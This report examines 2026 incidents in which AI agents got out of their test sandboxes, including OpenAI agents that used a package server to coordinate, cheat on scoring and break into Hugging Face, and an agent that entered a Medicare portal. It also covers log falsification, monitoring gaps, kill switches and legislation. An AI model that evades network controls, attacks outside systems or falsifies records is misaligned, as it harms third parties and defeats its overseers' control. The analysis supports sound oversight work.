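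The incidents involved six runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Testing the barrier directly is much easier. A company that has blocked its agent's internet access can try to reach an outside address from the agent's computer before each job, and if the connection succeeds, the block isn't working. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped.

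### A network block with a way around it

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox even though its network block was working. The company was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model trained for persistence. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal package server that could fetch files from outside.

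OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, have never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks started looking for ways to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts about 1,200 agents that used the package server as an unauthorised message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

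METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. They believed the scorer would check whether they had found their answers legitimately. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to defeat this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before and after the attack:

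| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server | Responders investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and brought up a rebuilt version |
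| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt server | OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |

The monitoring alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

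The repair in early July closed the weaknesses that OpenAI knew about, but left the same server between the agents and the internet. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents had found another way through it. On 9 July the outbound network block stopped an agent from connecting to the internet directly. The agent then got through using the package server, which the block had to leave accessible for the agents to do their work.

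The package server was also a shared cause of failure. It supplied software, gave agents a route out of the sandbox and let supposedly isolated agents coordinate. OpenAI cut its research environment off from the server on 20 July and initially blocked all outbound traffic. OpenAI concludes in its report that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another.

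### How Hugging Face and OpenAI stopped the attack

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the agents from reaching its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected the intrusion. The company revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

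Over a weekend, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

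The agents took credentials and limited internal data, including four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets. When its investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, the providers' application-level safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The investigators used a model on their own computers instead. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should check in advance that the model will accept such material.

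OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, after finding Hugging Face credentials in its investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials.

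By then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure. An alert from OpenAI's security monitoring tool arrived at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool's sensors. Some agents regained administrator access with material left behind by the earlier attack, so cleaning up after an incident has to include replacing any keys that agents may have copied.

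OpenAI had shut down all known work involving that family of research models by 23 July, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. It now calculates that its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, which the staff on call had declined to do on 27 June.

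### A break-in found two months later

In the Australian case, nobody appears to have stopped the agent while it was working. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

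Cutting off the agent's internet access would have made the research impossible, so the next barrier was each website's own access control. The institute's access control held, but a flaw in the Medicare portal let the agent in without a password. OpenAI could have added its own barrier, such as a proxy that holds unusual traffic for approval.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw non-public aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent also created a small test file on the server, so it could change something as well as read it.

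OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, because it wanted to check the facts first. It emailed the warning to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the break-in nine days after the email.

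Services Australia did not detect the intrusion itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without an email from OpenAI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised and said that OpenAI had learned to notify others even when its information was incomplete.

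### Where the time went

In most of these incidents, detecting the problem took far longer than deciding to stop the agents or stopping them. AISI took up to three days to notice its agents' behaviour and about an hour to stop it. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incidents and stopped its tests on the day the review began, so a faster off switch would have made little difference in either case.

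At OpenAI, the decision also took too long. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If the alert had taken another 30 minutes to reach them, staff following this rule would have paused the tests on 19 July soon after 13.00, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14.43. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

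Much of the protection came from parties that had no part in the tests. Hugging Face cut off its attackers, PyPI removed a malicious package, and a software maintainer refused dangerous code. These defences work even when the agent's operator hasn't noticed a problem. But an operator can't rely on them, since Services Australia and the organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

### The limits of incident evidence

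The 2026 incidents all happened during tests in which the models lacked some or all of their usual safeguards. They are therefore better evidence of what happens when only the lower layers remain to stop an agent than of how often a customer's agent would get as far. OpenAI reports that using the harness and instructions from its Codex product could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate, based on preliminary experiments it designed after the incident. Anthropic believes that its public models' safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found. Independent tests would be needed to confirm either claim.

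Most accounts of these incidents come from the organisations whose agents caused them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, give the most independent account of the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR says the official scope began on 26 June, though nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards or OpenAI's response were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that, except where it says otherwise, the removals weren't important to its conclusions.

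The two reports disagree on whether the agents falsified records. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The reports may differ because the two teams looked at different records. The disagreement matters to anyone who relies on logs to reconstruct an incident.

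Successful interventions are rarely reported. The Australian health institute's refusal became public only because the same agent got in somewhere else. If a network block stops 1,000 attempts and fails once, outsiders will probably hear only about the failure, so these cases can't show how often infrastructure controls work.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic's review and OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare break-in both followed the attack that Hugging Face detected. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI is now reviewing tests back to November 2025 and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents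 from major developers breaking out of tests, faking results or acting against their users' intentions. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases and to have access to the models and their training data.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | Limit that failed | Lower layer | Who noticed | Time until the stop | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Instruction to change nothing | None prevented deletion; rollback worked afterwards | The customer | Nobody stopped it before the deletion | Temporary loss of about 2,400 records |
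| AISI's tests, July 2026 | The models' own restraint | AISI had left internet access open on purpose | AISI's general monitoring; a maintainer also refused the code | Up to three days, including an hour after the alert | No resulting real-world harm found |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | The models' judgement of what was real | Network isolation, wrongly configured | Anthropic, in a later review; PyPI removed the package | About three months after the earliest incident; about an hour for the package | Access to three organisations; malicious code ran on 15 systems |
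| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | The models' own restraint and the sandbox | The network block held, but agents went around it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face cut access after about two days; OpenAI began stopping the tests after eight | Stolen credentials, private code and limited internal data |
| OpenAI's agent and Medicare, June 2026 | The model's own restraint | One website refused access; another had a flaw | OpenAI, in a later review | No known stop; discovery took up to 55 days | Access to non-public statistics and file names |

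## Real shutdowns, drills and surveys of readiness

In most of these incidents, people learned of the problem late and then had to find the agents. In 2025 and 2026, companies also stopped AI systems they knew were running. These cases show more clearly how well stop controls work and the downsides of using them.

### Anthropic's suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model, had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

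That Friday the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its export control powers and the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the order but obeyed it.

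Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5.21 p.m. in Washington. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening. Americans lost access too because the company could switch off a model but had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The suspension is good evidence that a platform can stop a hosted model. Anthropic cut off customers around the world within hours, without relying on their applications. But the suspension covered only these two models. When Anthropic later tested the reported technique, it found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have continued with one of those models.

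Restoring access took longer than removing it. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives the length as two weeks. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

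Before the restart, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The shutdown therefore gave the company time to repair an application-level safeguard. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, so some disruption to users continued after the restart.

### What the suspension cost users

A legal article on Mondaq notes that the order cut off British users without warning and that they probably had little claim to compensation. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and exclude liability for the customer's losses. Running the model in a British data centre wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic could still have shut the service down from abroad.

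The article describes a hypothetical accountancy practice that uses an agent to sign up new clients. The practice might manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous, and a nineteen-day loss would fall between the two.

The disruption was probably milder than the length of the suspension suggests. The models had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have reorganised their work around them, and Anthropic's older models kept running. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but published no estimate of customers' losses. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would be a harder test.

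The furniture maker could prepare by keeping a second model ready, preferably from another supplier. Mondaq also suggests using older models where they are good enough, since a government is less likely to order their shutdown. An automatic switch between models could defeat a deliberate stop, so the company can put both models behind the same payment gate and have its shutdown plan close both accounts. The agent would then keep running on the second model if the first supplier had an outage, but the finance director could still order it stopped on either model.

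### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI could pause work more selectively because the research was its own and it knew what each job was for. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it first paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code and then decided job by job what could resume.

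OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes another two-week pause, this time in reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but smaller runs went ahead so that researchers could study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as a pause in some aspects of training.

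Some exceptions were necessary, because researchers can't test a repair on a model that nobody is allowed to run. OpenAI also gave safety and alignment work priority when moving work to its more secure environments. But each exception needs its own limits on what the model can reach, because it leaves the model running.

Before work could resume, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes around code written by models. It redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also required monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. As of 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting because they hadn't met the new standard.

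### The September stop that didn't happen automatically

A month later, a research model found a gap in its sandbox's network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, they were confused about whether it should have, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

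If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. The automatic stop may even have slowed people down, because they can assume that a run is safe if it hasn't been stopped automatically. The furniture maker's plan should require the person on duty to stop the agent at once if an automatic stop should have worked and hasn't.

OpenAI then paused certain training, testing and other use of its most capable models where tools were involved. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.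 The August repairs had evidently left several ways to escape.

OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred internet access for this training. OpenAI said that in its tests it hadn't found an easy route to the internet that also let agents hide from its monitors.

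Outsiders haven't confirmed that the repairs are sufficient. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this. In both pauses, OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

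### A central off switch for research

OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room for stopping research jobs. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing any output. If someone has stopped the job, the software produces no output, so the stop works even if the job ignores an instruction to shut down.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports two other features that bring the design closer to a reference monitor. OpenAI continually checks whether any model is running outside the system. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, requests to the models are blocked until it recovers, so a fault can also halt a great deal of legitimate research. When OpenAI announced the system, this blocking covered only research on its frontier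 models, though the company planned to extend it within days.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking them for every request. If the furniture maker's faulty agent were making two £500 payments a second, it could make another 70, worth £35,000, in that time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. A faster switch wouldn't have helped in September while staff were still deciding. The monitor can now send the order itself, which could remove that delay for the problems it recognises. Programs that are already running may continue, as with any stop at the model service. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or figures for how often the system has been used and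 how often the alarm was false.

### Waymo's cars all ask for help at once

A stop that depends on a person can also fail because too many systems need that person at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put traffic lights out.

A Waymo car drives itself but can send requests for help to a remote employee in unusual situations. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and occasionally request human confirmation that it is safe to go. On the day of a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but many sent requests at once, which created a backlog. Waymo acknowledges that the delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

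Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and he called the incident an "operational management failure". The company had set up the confirmation checks in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. A team large enough to handle scattered requests can still be far too small when one event affects the whole fleet.

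According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the original fire at PG&E, the electricity company. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to get a car moved, so this outside means of intervention failed from the same cause.

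More staff might not have cleared the streets quickly. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, according to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school. An employee who helps one car at a time may be unable to free a car until a colleague has moved the one in front.

As the power cut went on, Waymo paused its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic. This was a better way to stop the cars than leaving each one where it was, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction isn't safe.

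Waymo is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for human confirmation, but it removes a person from some decisions in the conditions that prompted the checks. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the change is safe, because Waymo doesn't report how many involved human confirmation. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

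The furniture maker's clerk could face the same problem. If a filter flags 1% of 2,000 invoices a week, the clerk checks about four a day, which takes 20 minutes at five minutes each. If the supplier database breaks down and the payment gate refers every invoice to the clerk, 400 arrive in a day, which is more than 33 hours of work. The clerk's usual response time wouldn't predict how long an emergency would wait in that queue. An unpaid invoice can wait more safely than a car in a junction, so the gate should hold whatever the clerk hasn't reached and put the largest or most unusual payments at the top.

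### Stand-down drills

Organisations can test whether they are able to stop an agent before an emergency occurs. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach any systems. The drill has to involve agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time wouldn't have revealed that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly separate agents could communicate.

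Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a more detailed version for broadband operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Somebody then checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the tasks given to other agents ended, and the logs recorded it all.

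The agent's credential should still have time left when the employee cancels it. Otherwise it might expire during the drill, and the company would not learn whether cancellation works. Tsipursky also wants the checks to be independent of the agent's own control screen, because a green light there may show only that the visible part has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical failure of this kind in a military supply system, where the main screen acknowledges the order to stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. It adds that operators should show they can continue essential work without the AI.

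The furniture maker could run the drill with a separate bank account containing £100 and ten payments of £1 to another account it owns. The main agent hands half of the payments to a sub-agent, and some payments wait in the bank's queue. An employee who didn't plan the drill then follows the shutdown plan while a colleague times each step. The company checks the result with the bank's records, the credential issuer and the model service, and doesn't rely on the agent's own report. Running the drill once on a Sunday would also show whether anyone answers the telephone at the weekend.

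One successful drill wouldn't establish much. Even if the company ran the drill every month for a year and every stop worked, the chance of failure at the next one could still plausibly be as high as 22%. A failed drill is more informative because it usually reveals something to repair. Tsipursky recommends making that repair before giving the agent any more authority.

Neither Tsipursky nor Homeland Security Newswire reports the results of a drill, so the case for drills rests on reasoning and past incidents. Some laboratory evidence supports testing teams of agents. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study in which agents sometimes interfered with another agent's shutdown, though the study doesn't show that they would do so in real use.

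### What organisations say they can do

Surveys suggest that few organisations could pass such a drill. In a 2026 survey of 900 technology leaders, only 6% said they could revoke an agent's access everywhere within an hour. The survey's sponsor, Gravitee (2026), sells software for managing agents and controlling their access, so it benefits if companies believe they are unprepared.

Other surveys used easier or different questions. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed security chiefs for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* and found that 26% could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, while 5% couldn't identify or stop one at all.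 SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a survey in which 32% could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes.

The most optimistic answers came from a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, 90% of the IT leaders surveyed believed they could "root out" rogue agents, though only about a quarter expected to gauge the effects within minutes.

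Much of the gap between 6% and 90% probably comes from the wording. "Root out" sets no deadline, whereas Gravitee's question set a one-hour limit and required the agent to lose access everywhere. A company that can cancel an agent's main login in five minutes but doesn't know where the agent's other keys are could honestly give Okta a good answer and Gravitee a bad one. Gravitee's question is closer to what the furniture maker needs, because one token that still worked was enough for its sub-agent to prepare Monday's payments.

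With 900 respondents, chance alone would shift Gravitee's 6% by less than two percentage points. The larger uncertainties are who chose to answer and whether they were right about their own systems. A vendor has a reason to make readiness look low, but respondents may also overestimate it. For example, OpenAI's staff expected their run in September to stop automatically, and would presumably have said so if surveyed the week before.

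Records of actual failures avoid some of these problems. Financial Express reports that Oren Perez, in *The Law of Stop*, analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80% had no usable stop. That figure probably overstates how often stops are missing, because a system stopped in time may never appear in a list of incidents. Perez attributes four in five of the cases without a usable stop to a gap in legal authority rather than in technology.

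## Who may order a stop: laws, bills and objections

If Perez is right that most missing stops are due to a gap in legal authority, better technology alone won't provide them. The furniture maker can stop its own agent at any time. The law matters when a company doesn't notice a problem, doesn't want to lose a day's work, or depends on another company to act. Legislators then have to decide who must be able to stop an AI system, and whether a government may order a stop.

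### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

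Article 14 requires the stop to leave the system in a safe state, which many off switches don't ensure. But it doesn't require the stop to be outside the application. A button in the harness might satisfy the wording even if it does nothing when the harness is faulty, although a regulator could then argue that the oversight wasn't effective.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Suppliers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is therefore optional, and Article 15 sets no test of independence like the one chemical plants use to decide what counts as a layer of protection. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight of that system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

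The EU AI Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. A furniture maker in the EU would probably need a stop button for software that ranks job applicants, but not for an agent that pays suppliers and could empty the company's bank account.

Article 55 applies to the largest general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any serious risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 doesn't explicitly require developers to maintain an off switch, but under Article 93 the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

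Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later. Articles 14 and 15 don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

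### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed American proposal for a kill switch, an emergency means of shutting a system down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The copy on Lieu's website dates from ten days earlier, but news reports on the introduced bill give the same thresholds and penalties.

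The bill covers a company that offers its AI technology to others, for example as a hosted service, if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The furniture maker is far from meeting these conditions, but its model supplier might meet them.

If "such technology" in the bill means a particular model, the revenue test would exempt the newest and most powerful models until at least the January after their release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, so that model earned nothing in 2025. The secretary of Homeland Security could prevent this exemption when updating the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

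Covered companies would have to be able to do four things: stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Any of these would count:

- An AI system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down, or interferes with it.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
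- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

After an incident, the secretary could order the company to act in proportion to the danger. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check.

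A company that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's income from the technology in 25 days. But a company that earned $20 billion a year from its models would take in about $55 million a day, so defying an order to shut everything down could cost less than obeying it. The bill also lets the government seek a court order, which would be more effective than fines against such a company.

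According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack

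Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But the bill might not cover that attack, as Broadband Breakfast points out. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

Lieu and Moran could answer that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers were not part of that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a test includes whatever the agents do during it.

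A second difficulty is that the bill may not cover a company's unreleased models, even when it covers the released ones, because it is aimed at technology that a company offers to others. OpenAI was already selling one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the other.

Without the exclusion for tests, the attack would probably count as a loss of control, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI hadn't given them. Nobody would have to prove $100 million in damage. Even so, a government order would have come too late. The secretary couldn't have sent one to the right company until OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

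The reporting rule might have helped more in the Australian case. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the company told Services Australia. But that break-in also happened during an internal test. Any report would have gone to Homeland Security, and the bill doesn't require a company to warn the victim.

Excluding tests makes sense because developers deliberately check whether their models will sabotage a shutdown, and some might run fewer checks if they had to report every case of sabotage. A narrower exclusion could cover only conduct that stays inside the test environment. Developers could then provoke bad behaviour there without having to report it, but would have to report an agent that reached a stranger's server. The EU's AI Act may have a similar gap, because it generally excludes research, testing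 and development before a model or system goes on the market.

### Other proposals in Washington and California

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill with support from both parties, would let the government act before an incident. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Since this power covers development, it seems more likely to apply to an unreleased model. Officials would also have to predict a catastrophe, which is harder than establishing that an incident has happened.

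As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing some new duties on developers. In November Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, published an outline that would keep state laws where they give more protection. She had not published a revised bill by 26 November.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September. A single objection blocks such a request, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. This stopped the bill from advancing by the faster procedure but didn't defeat it. Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy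 rejected as another delay.

Two days later Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to gather experts and recommend changes to state law. One proposal is a kill switch for the most advanced models, though the order doesn't yet require companies to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. He announced the experts on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026), and the recommendations were due by 16 November.

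*Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that California's proposal would have an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works. This is an advantage over the federal bill, H.R. 9917, which requires an audit only after a company has carried out an emergency order. Under the federal bill, officials might discover that a switch was broken only when they needed it, as OpenAI's staff did in September.

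The experts are also considering whether companies should have to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack. California's current law mainly covers far larger harm. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law defines catastrophic risk as involving at least 50 deaths, more than $1 billion in theft or damage, or chemical or biological weapons.

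| Measure | Who decides to stop | When | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | The people overseeing a high-risk system | When they judge it necessary | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 93 | The European Commission, by a request to the developer | When necessary and appropriate to enforce the rules or limit risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
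| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary, by an order to the company | After a covered incident | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Introduced; changes proposed in November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When the developer chooses | Fast route blocked on 16 September 2026 |
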